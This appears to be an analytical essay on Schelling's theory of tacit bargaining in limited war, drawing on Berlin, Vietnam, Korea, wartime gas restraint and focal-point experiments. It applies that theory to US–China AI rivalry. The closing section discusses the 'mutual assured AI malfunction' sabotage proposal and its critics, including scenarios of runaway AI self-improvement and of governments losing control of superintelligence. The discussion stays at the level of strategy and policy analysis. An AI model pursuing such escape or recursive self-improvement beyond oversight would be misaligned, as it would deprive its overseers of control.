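# Thomas Schelling on limited war as bargaining, and tacit limits in US–China AI competition

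## Schelling's account of war as bargaining

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who argued that enemies at war are usually also negotiating. They bargain through force, often without speaking, and part of what they settle is how far the war will go. His argument mainly concerns limited war, in which each side refrains from using some of its weapons or attacking some targets or territory within its reach. It became a standard part of American nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to the competition between the United States and China, asking whether two governments that distrust each other could come to limit the AI they build without signing a treaty.

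Schelling had practised bargaining as a trade negotiator in the 1940s, and he wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) while working as a strategist at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's think tank, as the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War* (2005). He was at Harvard by the time he published *Arms and Influence* (1966), and he won the Nobel prize in economics in 2005. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the game theorist Myerson (2009) ranks *The Strategy of Conflict* among the most influential books in the history of social science. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the modern study of coercion to *Arms and Influence*.

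### The argument

Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that diplomacy is bargaining between parties who each control something the other wants. It requires some common interest, "if only in the avoidance of mutual damage", which enemies at war often have. When each can do the other more harm than the quarrel is worth, both would prefer some ways of ending or containing the fight to fighting it out.

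Schelling thought of adversaries' conflict and their common interest as one structure. A threat of mutual harm only works on somebody who wants to avoid the harm, so each side uses the shared interest in avoiding it to get its way. In the preface to a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar of class struggle and nuclear strategy who had seen the two as separate until he read the book late in his career.

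An army can seize ground, hold it or throw an invader out without the enemy's cooperation. It can also cause pain, which by itself gains and protects nothing. Apart from revenge or sport, the only use of causing pain is to change what somebody does, so Schelling wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power." He illustrated the difference with a hold from unarmed combat. A strong man can knock another man out, but to get him to jail it is easier to use a grip that hurts until he walks there himself. Unlike taking by force, which succeeds when force is used, coercion succeeds best when the violence stays in reserve, because the victim complies in the hope of avoiding further pain.

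That makes coercion difficult. The side that threatens has to know what its opponent values. The opponent has to understand which conduct will bring the pain and which will stop it, and has to believe that giving in will stop it. Giving in must also be less bad for the opponent than holding out. Schelling thought coercion was impossible where the two sides' interests are wholly opposed.

Schelling divided coercion into deterrence, a threat meant to keep an opponent from acting, and compellence, his own word for a threat or use of force meant to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. Compellence is usually harder because a government has to start something and keep it up until the other side responds, whereas to deter it can draw a line and wait. A government that compels also has to set a deadline, "otherwise tomorrow never comes". Anne-Marie Slaughter, who wrote the introduction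 to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, argues that American warships that occasionally sail through disputed waters in the South China Sea may deter China from firing on them but could never compel it to stop building artificial islands there.

Nuclear weapons made this bargaining urgent. In most earlier wars, an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could do the most harm to the enemy's people, and the losing side could surrender before then. A nuclear power can devastate a country without first defeating its forces. Restraint that begins only after victory is therefore too late, and "restraint, to occur at all, must occur during war itself".

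Schelling argued that the two sides in a limited war bargain over both its outcome and the way they fight it, and this claim matters most for later attempts to apply his theory. The outcome includes who keeps the territory and on what terms the fighting stops. The way they fight includes the weapons they use, the targets they hit and the countries they leave out of the war. A government that bombs a new kind of target does damage and also proposes a new rule for the war, while one that leaves the target alone proposes to keep the old rule. Even a beaten enemy has something to offer. Schelling observed, in a passage that a blog has reprinted under the heading *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), that in 1945 the United States wanted a Japanese government still able to order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender.

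Much of this bargaining is tacit, meaning that the parties cannot or will not negotiate openly and instead bargain through actions and mutual expectations. They can settle on a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to expect it. Schelling's main examples of limits that enemies reached this way were the boundaries of the Korean War and the non-use of poison gas in the Second World War.

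### Berlin, 1961

Schelling soon had the chance to advise President John F. Kennedy on West Berlin. The city lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and NATO could not relieve it with conventional forces. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had threatened its Western status since late 1958. Kennedy read Schelling's memo, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis" (July 5, 1961), over the weekend of July 21 while preparing a national address. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that the memo had made a "deep impression". The historian Francis Gavin quotes it at length in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), a critical essay on Schelling.

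The memo dismissed the obvious courses. Moscow would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear attack. Washington would hardly stop fighting just because it had lost a conventional battle. If NATO used nuclear weapons to win the local fight, the fighting would either pause or grow into a general war that made the local fight irrelevant.

The remaining purpose of nuclear use was to send a message. Schelling told Kennedy that Washington had to prepare for a contest of nerves in which each explosion was a move in the bargaining. In his words, "Destroying the target is incidental to the message the detonation conveys." Whether the Americans fired one weapon or a thousand mattered because of what both governments would infer about risk, intent and the "implied 'proposal' for the conduct or termination of war". The two sides would thus be bargaining over both how the war was fought and how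 it ended. Gavin reads the advice as extending to a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Schelling did not say when it should come, though Gavin assumes he meant only after NATO had begun to lose on the ground.

Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense during the crisis, thought this hopeless. "If 3 used, they might use 6; then you hit them with 12," he told an interviewer in 1983, and sooner or later somebody would conclude that it was sensible to exploit the advantage and strike first. He called it "a mug's game". An interview given two decades later is poor evidence of what officials argued in 1961, but the worry about a first strike was real at the time. On September 5, 1961, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff sent General Maxwell Taylor a paper on air planning and Berlin, now posted by the National Security Archive, and a limited surprise attack on the Soviet Union was among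 the options before Kennedy that autumn.

Nitze's arithmetic is a problem even by Schelling's own reasoning, because a bargain over how to fight needs a stopping place that both sides can recognise, and nothing marks out six weapons, or twelve, as that place. The memo contains a partial reply, since Schelling judged success by how well the United States managed the risk. But Washington could not manage that risk alone if a Soviet commander might mistake the demonstration for the start of a general attack. Kennedy never ordered such a demonstration.

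Schelling's thinking had by then spread among the officials handling the crisis. In August 1961 they planned a simulation, the *Berlin Decision Exercise* (1961), and justified such games partly on the grounds that they "emphasize the bargaining relation between adversaries". The proposed list of participants put Schelling in the group that would observe and run the game, and John McNaughton among the players from the Pentagon.

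### The bombing of North Vietnam

McNaughton, a friend and protégé of Schelling's, was assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs by 1964. South Vietnam was then losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents supported by North Vietnam. In November a working group prepared three options for President Lyndon Johnson, which McNaughton drafted, according to Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*. The mildest would continue existing aid and answer attacks on Americans with single reprisals. The harshest, which officials nicknamed "the full squeeze", called for heavy bombing and the mining of harbours, with no early talks. The middle option, "progressive squeeze and talk", would slowly increase pressure on the North, with a standing offer to stop and negotiate. Johnson's conduct of the war came closest to this option.

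McNaughton wanted the United States to "'negotiate' by an optimum combination of words and deeds". The bombing was meant to show Hanoi that Washington was committed and would inflict more pain until Hanoi stopped supporting the insurgency. It was also meant to show Moscow and Beijing that the Americans wanted neither a base nor the destruction of North Vietnam. Rosen found that officials considered what even small moves would signal. The State Department proposed sending twelve fighters to Thailand, though they would have had no real effect on enemy supply lines. McNaughton tried to replace the first Marines bound for Da Nang with a lighter airborne brigade, apparently because heavy equipment would suggest that the Americans had come to stay.

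Some officials doubted from the start that it would work. A review committee under General Victor Krulak judged that Hanoi's leaders were tough and would not yield unless the damage was very great. The working group itself conceded that its measures would almost certainly leave North Vietnam able to keep supporting the war.

The sustained bombing campaign Rolling Thunder began in March 1965. The Americans paused it from May 13 to 18 to see whether Hanoi would respond. Secretary of State Dean Rusk later compared the pause to a phone call that the North Vietnamese had failed to pick up. Townsend Hoopes, a Pentagon official whose account Cooper cites in *When Narratives Clash*, remarked that Rusk never explained why the caller had not let the phone ring a little longer. Washington had meanwhile begun sending ground troops, and by late 1967 it had authorised 525,000. Rolling Thunder and the later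 Linebacker campaigns dropped a million tons of bombs on North Vietnam, according to Clodfelter's *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy* (2015). Hanoi kept fighting, and its army took Saigon in 1975.

The campaign therefore failed as compellence. Explanations for the failure differ, which matters to anyone who wants to use the theory again. *Schelling* (2005), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, blames the theory because Schelling expected governments to read military messages more or less as the sender meant them, whereas bombs reach many actors with different interests and may strengthen the hard-liners. Rosen blames Washington's preoccupation with signals, which he argues crowded out the question of how to win on the ground in the South and gave Johnson an easy way to put off harder decisions.

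Schelling's own conditions for coercion suggest another reason the bombing failed. Hanoi had to find complying less painful than being bombed, but Washington was asking it to abandon the cause for which it was fighting. A clearer signal would not have solved this problem, and the heavier bombing that the military wanted probably would not have either. Rosen, who criticizes the signalling strategy, concedes that heavier bombing would not have ended the war on good terms for the United States.

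In Vietnam, the bargaining over how to fight went better than the bargaining over the outcome. Johnson kept personal control of the target list so that he could ease off if China threatened to retaliate, and neither China nor the Soviet Union openly entered the war against the United States. This does not prove that American restraint kept them out, since both had their own reasons to avoid a larger war. But calling Vietnam a complete failure of Schelling's theory overlooks the difference between the two kinds of bargaining.

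Accounts differ on how much Schelling influenced American strategy in Vietnam. Kaplan gives him a "crucial role" in the strategies of controlled escalation and punitive bombing, and says that Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted Schelling's concept in early 1964. Gavin, more cautiously, calls the theory an inspiration that reached policy through McNaughton's plans. Although the Lawyers, Guns & Money post expresses doubts about the theory, it accuses the writer Todd Gitlin of exaggerating Schelling's contribution to the war. Gitlin had traced Rolling Thunder to Schelling's experiments with bargaining games.

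The evidence better supports the claim that Schelling influenced American strategy in Vietnam than the claim that he authored it. In Rosen's reading of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, officials in 1961 and 1962 thought mainly about how to beat guerrillas. They turned to signals as the stakes rose, and General Taylor, a career soldier, was among the keenest on them. Rosen also treats the political scientist Robert Osgood, whose *Limited War* came out in 1957, as a founder of the doctrine alongside Schelling. These men brought experience as well as ideas, and *Tempered by war* (Basha i Novosejt and McNulty, 2022) looks to the wartime service of McNaughton and two other officials to explain their part in the escalation. In May 1970 Schelling led a group of Harvard academics to the White House to object to the invasion of Cambodia in a meeting with Henry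 Kissinger, their former colleague (*Resisting the long war*, 2015), though this later protest does not settle how far he had shaped the strategy.

### Gavin's criticism

Gavin thinks the problem goes deeper than one memo or one campaign, because Schelling recommended two conflicting goals at about the same time. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), written with Morton Halperin, Schelling wanted "strategic stability," in which the superpowers accepted that each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had a reason to start a war. But in *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence*, he explained how a government might deliberately raise the danger of war to frighten an opponent into backing down, which he called the manipulation of risk.

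Gavin also thinks the strategists' history was weak. Schelling and his colleagues feared a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor and an accidental war like that of 1914. But in 1941 Washington was demanding that Japan leave China and give up its gains in Southeast Asia. Both governments understood that war was likely, and only the place of the attack was a surprise. The strategists also believed that in 1914 mobilisation timetables had pushed governments into a war they did not want, but Gavin writes that most historians today see a deliberate political process. He finds it startling that Schelling both feared such accidents and proposed to exploit the fear of them.

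Schelling has a partial answer to the charge of contradiction. He denied that *Arms and Influence* recommended any policy, and remarked there that "policies ought to be consistent, but interesting principles almost always conflict". A book about how threats work can describe both stability and brinkmanship. The two even depend on each other, since a government can only exploit the risk of an unwanted war if neither side wants the war. None of this excuses the Berlin memo, because there Schelling was telling a president what to plan for.

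If Gavin is right that Schelling misread 1914 and Pearl Harbor, then Schelling overrated the danger that weapons and timetables would start a war by themselves, and arms control seems less urgent than he claimed. But his account of how enemies keep a war limited relies on other cases, chiefly Korea and poison gas, which Gavin does not challenge.

Gavin concludes that politics comes first with new technologies, including AI. He cites the Berlin crisis, which ended through a political settlement rather than arms control. It subsided by 1963, when the United States committed itself to keeping West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin. Washington and Beijing may well share an interest in controlling AI, both between themselves and as it spreads to others, but he expects peace to rest more on political understandings than on limits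 to the technology. He thinks that what states want to do with a new technology may matter more than which technologies they possess. Yet Gavin himself describes the 1963 settlement as a set of "interconnected and implicit bargains", so the superpowers reached the political accommodation he prefers largely by the tacit means that Schelling had described.

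## How rivals settle on a limit without negotiating

Schelling worked out those tacit means in the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, starting with people whose interests don't conflict. When a man and his wife lose each other in a department store, both want to meet, but neither can ask where the other has gone. Each should go where the other will go, but that depends on where the other expects the first to go, and so on without end. They can meet if some place is so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too.

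Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample, usually of about forty people. When they had to name heads or tails and match an unseen partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet a stranger somewhere in New York City, most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all picked noon. Schelling thought the choice of station might reflect where he had found his respondents, in New Haven, Connecticut. The obvious choice depends on who is choosing, and it also has to be the only one of its kind. When people had to meet on a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven chose the house and would all have met, while four each chose a different crossroads.

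Schelling then set the players' interests against each other. In one game, A and B chose heads or tails without communicating, for these prizes:

| | B chooses heads | B chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses heads** | A gets $3, B gets $2 | nothing |
| **A chooses tails** | nothing | A gets $2, B gets $3 |

Of the 22 people who played A, 16 chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 who played B. If all the players had held out for $3, none of them would have won anything. The B's who chose heads were right to accept the smaller prize. Against these A's, heads gave a B 16 chances in 22 of winning $2, worth about $1.45, while tails gave 6 chances in 22 of winning $3, worth about $0.82.

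The A's took nearly all the benefit. If every A played every B, 58 percent of the pairs would match, compared with 50 percent if they all tossed coins. The average A would win $1.66, while the average B would win $1.25, the same as by tossing coins. Conceding was still the best a B could do given how the A's played.

In another game, closer to war, two commanders each had to draw the line their troops would occupy on a map with a river, roads and buildings. If the lines overlapped or left a sizeable gap, the troops would fight and both sides would suffer. On one side 14 of 22 people drew their line along the river, and on the other 14 of 23 did. The rest (15 people by Schelling's count, though his own figures leave 17) scattered over almost as many lines as there were people. The river was clearly the best choice for both commanders. Yet if the players had been paired at random, both would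 have chosen it only 39 percent of the time, and nearly all the other pairs would have fought.

Extra information can also weaken a focal point. In a game about sharing a $25 tax, most players divided it in proportion to the two incomes they had been shown. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. He suggested that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can try to obscure it by adding such details.

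These were small samples, and Schelling did not rely heavily on them. He wrote that the analysis gave "no new strong sense of probability" that enemies would find a limit. He thought the limits in Korea and the non-use of gas were better evidence of that than the games, which mainly showed where to look for the terms.

### Later experiments

Economists have since repeated such games with real money and found that conflicting interests hurt coordination more than Schelling's results suggest. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had players choose between options labelled X and Y. When any match paid both players $5, 76 percent chose X, enough for a random pair to match 64 percent of the time. When one player's prize rose to $5.10 for matching on X and the other's rose to $5.10 for matching on Y, the match rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50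 percent expected from tossing coins. The players who would earn more from X were now less likely to choose it than their partners were, so pairs often failed to match because each player chose the option that favoured the other. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more, and pairs matched 46 or 47 percent of the time. These figures come from a survey of the field by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

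Higher stakes do not always seem to help players coordinate. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the prizes from a tenth to three times the usual amount. Larger prizes improved coordination when both players stood to gain equally, but made no difference when the gains were unequal. This counts against assuming that the danger of a great war will by itself lead rivals to settle on the same limit.

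Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, got results closer to Schelling's by making the game look like a division of property. Two players claimed discs on a board, and each kept what they claimed unless both claimed the same disc, in which case neither got anything. When the two discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the one nearer their own base. They secured 65 percent of the available money, against 49 percent when the layout favoured no division. With discs worth 8 and 3, the layout raised the share from 46 to 51 percent, and with discs worth 10 and 1 it made no reliable difference. A conspicuous line can therefore settle a dispute, but it does so less reliably when it gives one side much less than the other.

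Governments usually know their own interests better than their rival's, and this too seems to make coordination harder. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, found that such cues helped only a little when players knew just their own payoffs. Deciding in groups may help governments, since the survey by Isoni and colleagues cites an experiment in which teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did. When players could exchange proposals for 90 seconds, they first made sure that nothing went unclaimed and then made the shares as equal as they could. The layout's only effect was to determine who got the larger share when some inequality was unavoidable.

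In most of these games the players moved once and could not watch each other, whereas armies can test a limit over months and respond to what they see. We can't estimate from the experiments how often enemies will find a limit, but the results make it unsafe to assume that the disadvantaged side will accept a line just because it is conspicuous.

### Poison gas

Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, because the parties cannot settle on a matter of degree without talking. He also concluded that they must be ready to accept whatever line stands out in the situation, even if it favours the enemy or inconveniences both, since there may be no other line that each can expect the other to accept.

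Schelling's example was gas in the Second World War. The belligerents could have adopted many rules, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defence, and some might have been fairer than a complete ban. But each side could only guess which rule the other had in mind, and one wrong guess might have ruined the chance of any limit. Both sides could understand "no gas" without explanation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons, but Schelling thought it merely gave the two sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, enforced only by the threat of retaliation in kind.

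The limit on gas in World War II was less complete than Schelling implied. Japan used gas in China, and by 1942 British officials had little doubt of it, according to *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994). Legro, a political scientist, also explains the restraint between Britain and Germany differently from Schelling. Both governments began the war wanting to limit three methods that international opinion had condemned: gas, the bombing of civilians, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. Only the limit on gas lasted. Legro argues that a limit survives accidents and provocations when the armed services dislike the weapon anyway, and breaks when the weapon suits their idea of how to win.

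British officers had disliked gas since the First World War, partly because it complicated the battlefield and brought in civilian chemists. The Royal Air Force did not want to give up bomb loads for it. When the War Office heard in late 1940 that Italy might soon use gas in Ethiopia, it ordered no publicity if it did. The army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because India was vulnerable to gas. In 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence of those attacks.

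They reacted quite differently to bombing. On the night of August 24, 1940, twelve German bombers overshot factories and refineries about twenty miles east of London and hit the capital, killing four people. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, had good reason to suspect an accident. The next day he ordered about a hundred bombers to Berlin. The British air force had spent two decades preparing to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, and Legro thinks this shaped the advice Churchill heard and the options he had.

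Schelling's first conclusion explains part of the contrast. A crew aiming at a refinery can hit a city by mistake, and the other side may not be able to tell the mistake from a new policy. But the limit that protected London and Berlin failed even though the two cities were about as conspicuous as targets could be. A clear line gives both sides a place to stop, but it can still fail if either side doesn't want to stop there.

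Fear of reprisal does not fully explain the restraint on gas either. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, adds that Germany had few of its newest agents in deliverable form when the war began, and later ran short of raw materials. A chapter in *The Culture of National Security* points out that the United States did not use gas against Japan even when it had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. Moral revulsion among the troops was apparently not the reason. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, in which up to 91 percent supported using gas against Japan, though only 24 percent would have used it first and 67 percent would have used it in retaliation. Most of those soldiers thought of the limit much as Schelling did, as a restraint that depended on the enemy's.

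### Korea

Both sides kept to several limits in the Korean War. The Americans did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons. Their opponents did not bomb the port of Pusan or the American bases in Japan, and did not attack American ships at sea except from the shore. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that within these limits both sides fought about as hard as armies had in the world wars.

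The Yalu stood out as both a river and a national border. The 38th parallel followed no natural feature, but it was marked on everyone's maps. Schelling thought the main alternative was the peninsula's narrow "waist". It was a shorter line to defend, and an army could have advanced or retreated to it without seeming bound to go further.

The parallel did not stop either army while it was winning. North Korea crossed it to begin the war, and the American-led forces crossed it in the autumn of 1950 on their way to the Chinese border. Schelling thought China then entered because it needed to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea, not because they had broken a rule. He fairly described the parallel as a focus for a stalemate. The limits on Manchuria, Japan and nuclear weapons are better evidence for his theory, because they held even when one side was losing badly. They also fit his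 second conclusion, since each side had to put up with a sanctuary from which the other could supply its war.

One apparent limit in Korea, that Soviet forces stayed out of the fighting, did not hold. The Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and man anti-aircraft guns, and they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. American intelligence soon found out. Washington said nothing, and the secret lasted until the United States declassified a set of intelligence documents about half a century later, according to a Lawfare review of *Secret Wars* by the political scientist Austin Carson.

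Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) that secrecy can keep a war limited. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting down Americans, the government might have found it hard not to retaliate. By hiding the air war, both governments could break a limit without having to widen the war. Carson calls this "tacit collusion". In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling doubted the belief that regular Soviet and American troops could never fight each other without starting a general war, and by then their airmen had already done so for more than two years.

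The reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) admire Carson's argument but find limits to it. Dan Reiter points out that China could not have hidden an intervention large enough to save North Korea. John Schuessler asks why governments should need secrecy to avoid a larger war if such a war would ruin them all. Carson answers that hawks at home may push for escalation anyway and that adversaries may misread each other. Even so, Korea complicates Schelling's account, in which both sides observe a limit that both can see. Both governments knew the limit had been breached, and the war stayed limited partly because the breach was hidden from other people.

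### How a precedent gains force

Both sides in Korea could tell nuclear weapons from all others. A rule that allowed only a few nuclear weapons, or only small ones, would have had no obvious stopping place. The demonstration strikes in Schelling's Berlin memo had the same problem. Schelling saw that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was partly a matter of convention, since an ordinary bombing raid could in principle match the explosive force of a small nuclear weapon. For his purposes, it was enough that everybody regarded the two as different and knew that everybody else did too.

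The restraint grew stronger the longer it lasted. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that if Washington had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons in later wars, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even without any military need, to make them ordinary. By holding back, it made them weapons of last resort. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used the atom against another for nineteen years, and Schelling remarked that those nineteen years were part of the reason for restraint. In his 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, he was thankful that the record was still unbroken.

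The same expectations would make a breach more dangerous. If both governments believe that the first nuclear explosion will bring rapid escalation, they will hesitate to cause it, but once it happens they will expect that escalation and may act on that expectation. Two sides that break a limit in the middle of a war may not find another in time. Schelling thought a government might therefore accept a limited defeat rather than cross a line first.

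How a government answers a breach also matters. If it replies in kind and in the same place, the enemy can see what it is replying to, but if it retaliates elsewhere by other means, the enemy has to guess what the new limits are. Schelling gave an example of a deliberate break with routine from late 1964. Syrian guns had often fired on Israeli outposts, and Israel had answered with ground fire. When the guns fired on civilians, Israel sent aircraft to silence them. Schelling had heard that the Israelis thought a serious departure by Syria deserved one of their own, even though it risked a wider war.

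### Preparing a limit in advance

Because nobody can count on finding a limit in the middle of a war, Schelling advised governments to settle in advance who would send and receive messages, on whose authority and with what equipment, and who would take over if those people were killed. In a nuclear war, the two sides might have only a moment to decide whether the fighting was still limited, and they could miss it if they spent twelve hours working out how to make contact. He also wanted governments to think about mediators, and even to practise using them, because a mediator's suggestion can become a focal point. In one of his games, a mediator proposed that the finder of $16 keep $5 as a reward, and all fifteen players wrote claims that fitted the proposal.

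A rival may refuse to discuss limits for strategic reasons as well as out of suspicion. If the United States was more willing to retaliate when it expected the war to stay limited, Moscow had a reason to avoid such talks. Preparing to limit a war makes it less destructive if it comes, but may also make a government more willing to start one. Schelling described this problem but did not solve it.

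Schelling suggested a way to coordinate with a rival who refuses to talk. Suppose two parachutists are in a plane and don't expect to have to jump. One idly remarks that if he had to find somebody on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. The other may think this is stupid, but if they do have to jump, he will remember the remark, know that the first man expects him to remember it, and climb the hill. So a proposal can work without an answer, as long as nobody makes a competing one.

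The experimental evidence is stronger for one-sided announcements than for silent coordination. The survey by Isoni and colleagues describes a 1993 experiment by the economist Russell Cooper and others, in which two players could reach either of two agreements. Each agreement gave 600 points to one player and 200 to the other, and each favored a different player. Without any message, the players reached the first player's preferred agreement 19 percent of the time. When that player could announce a choice in advance, with no obligation to keep to it, the figure rose to 96 percent. However, the other player could not reply, whereas a rival government can propose a different limit, and the two sides may then have two competing proposals to choose between.

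### Four questions for a proposed limit

Schelling stated that a tacit limit should differ in kind from the alternatives and that it should be unique. He did not list the ability to see a breach or to answer one as criteria, but both follow from his reliance on reciprocity. A government cannot make its restraint depend on its rival's unless it can tell what the rival is doing and has something to do in return. A proposed limit therefore has to face four questions:

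1. **Is it different in kind?** A ban on gas was. A ceiling on the size of nuclear weapons would not have been.
2. **Is it unique?** A single river can draw both armies, but if there are several equally good lines, each side has to guess which one the other will choose.
3. **Can each side see a breach?** It must also be able to tell a breach from an accident, as Britain had to when the bombs fell on London.
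4. **Can each side answer one?** The answer has to cost the offender enough to make the breach a bad bargain, and the offender has to recognise it as an answer and not as the start of a wider war.

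## Limits on building more powerful AI

The limits in the Korean War and the limit on poison gas restrained how armies used weapons they already had. The most ambitious proposals for AI ask the United States and China to hold back from building something, and building is harder to observe than use. A government may miss its rival's training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, whereas soldiers notice when gas is used against them.

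### The threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for AI dominance, and they think the fear of sabotage will discourage such bids. They call this balance mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

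Their main example of a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and build their own successors. Progress might then speed up so much that a lead of a few months became overwhelming. The sabotage would start with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or even wider hostilities.

They expect restraint because a rival that built superintelligence could either lose control of it, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Other governments would therefore act before the project was finished, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to start. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, extends it to Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first but could still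 threaten whoever does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that such threats would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues invoke Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist from RAND, but their reasoning is also close to Schelling's. Each side can hurt the other's project and uses that power to influence what the other builds. In Schelling's terms, MAIM is deterrence around a red line, and the line would become a limit only if both governments came to observe it.

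### What the critics doubt

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should provoke China if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. Each new model may seem too small an advance to fight over. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would rather stop advanced AI development altogether, raises the same problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and adds that a line drawn at fully automated research comes very late. Drawing it earlier is difficult because a model that gets better at general programming probably also gets better at AI research, even if nobody intends it.

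A government would also have trouble telling when its rival was approaching the line. Wildeford and Delaney think a state might hide data centres or spread the work among many sites, and that other states might not be able to tell how dangerous an AI had become even if they could see the project. MIRI notes that developers themselves often fail to predict what their next model will do, and that they can improve a model considerably after training it. MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. But the threat is hard to use this way if the government needs those inspections to know when to carry it out.

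The political scientist Michael Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in an essay that MAIM has no obvious threshold for an attack, a criticism Mazarr repeats later in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three described a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might attack because it misread them. They also doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

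Even a clear line might not deter a government. In a co-written essay, Mazarr argued that halting a project is about as bad for a government as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. This is a serious problem because, under Schelling's conditions, coercion requires giving in to be less bad than holding out, and a government that continues at least has a chance of keeping its project. Stopping becomes more attractive if the rival stops too, or if defiance would bring punishment beyond the loss of the project. But MIRI warns that threatening such punishment would make escalation more likely.

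Wildeford and Delaney question whether anybody would believe MAIM's threat. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also observe that governments now treat training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. By Schelling's reasoning, the limit that already stands out is the one against attacking, and MAIM's supporters would have to weaken it to establish one on building more powerful AI.

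### The reply, and an alternative

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that norms adapt to strategic realities. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments will see sabotage differently once they understand what superintelligence could do. They also think a red line can start out vague. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Governments could make the line more precise by talking, and if talks failed, early acts of sabotage would show that somebody had crossed it.

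MAIM's proponents reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't require a force that can survive a first strike or, in their view, certainty about who carried out the sabotage. A rival that continues anyway will at least have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

The reply is strongest on the last point, because a threat can slow a project without stopping it. But its claims about messages and attribution conflict. A government that can't tell who damaged its project, or whether the failure was an accident, can't learn from the damage which line it crossed. Even the bombing of Vietnam, which was openly American, failed to convey what Washington intended. The power grid is also an easier case, since a country can tell when its power goes out. The time available may shrink too. *Against racing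 to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

Mazarr prefers a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists making biological weapons. The United States would keep investing in AI, closely watch what others were building, and prepare its infrastructure and population for attacks and accidents. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and over many steps, with no single advance giving one country control. He concedes that a sudden breakthrough could change both governments' calculations.

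His proposed promise meets Schelling's tests better than MAIM does. "No attacks on AI projects" differs in kind from "a few small attacks", and it matches what governments already do, though covert sabotage would still be hard to detect. But the promise would not limit AI development, and Mazarr's advice to conceal and disperse AI facilities would make any later limit harder to verify.

None of these critiques cites Schelling, nor does the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. They raise some of the same problems, but draw on general deterrence theory and the comparison with nuclear weapons.

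### Three candidate limits

The four questions drawn from Schelling, about kind, uniqueness, visibility and response, expose different weaknesses in the three limits that governments might plausibly adopt.

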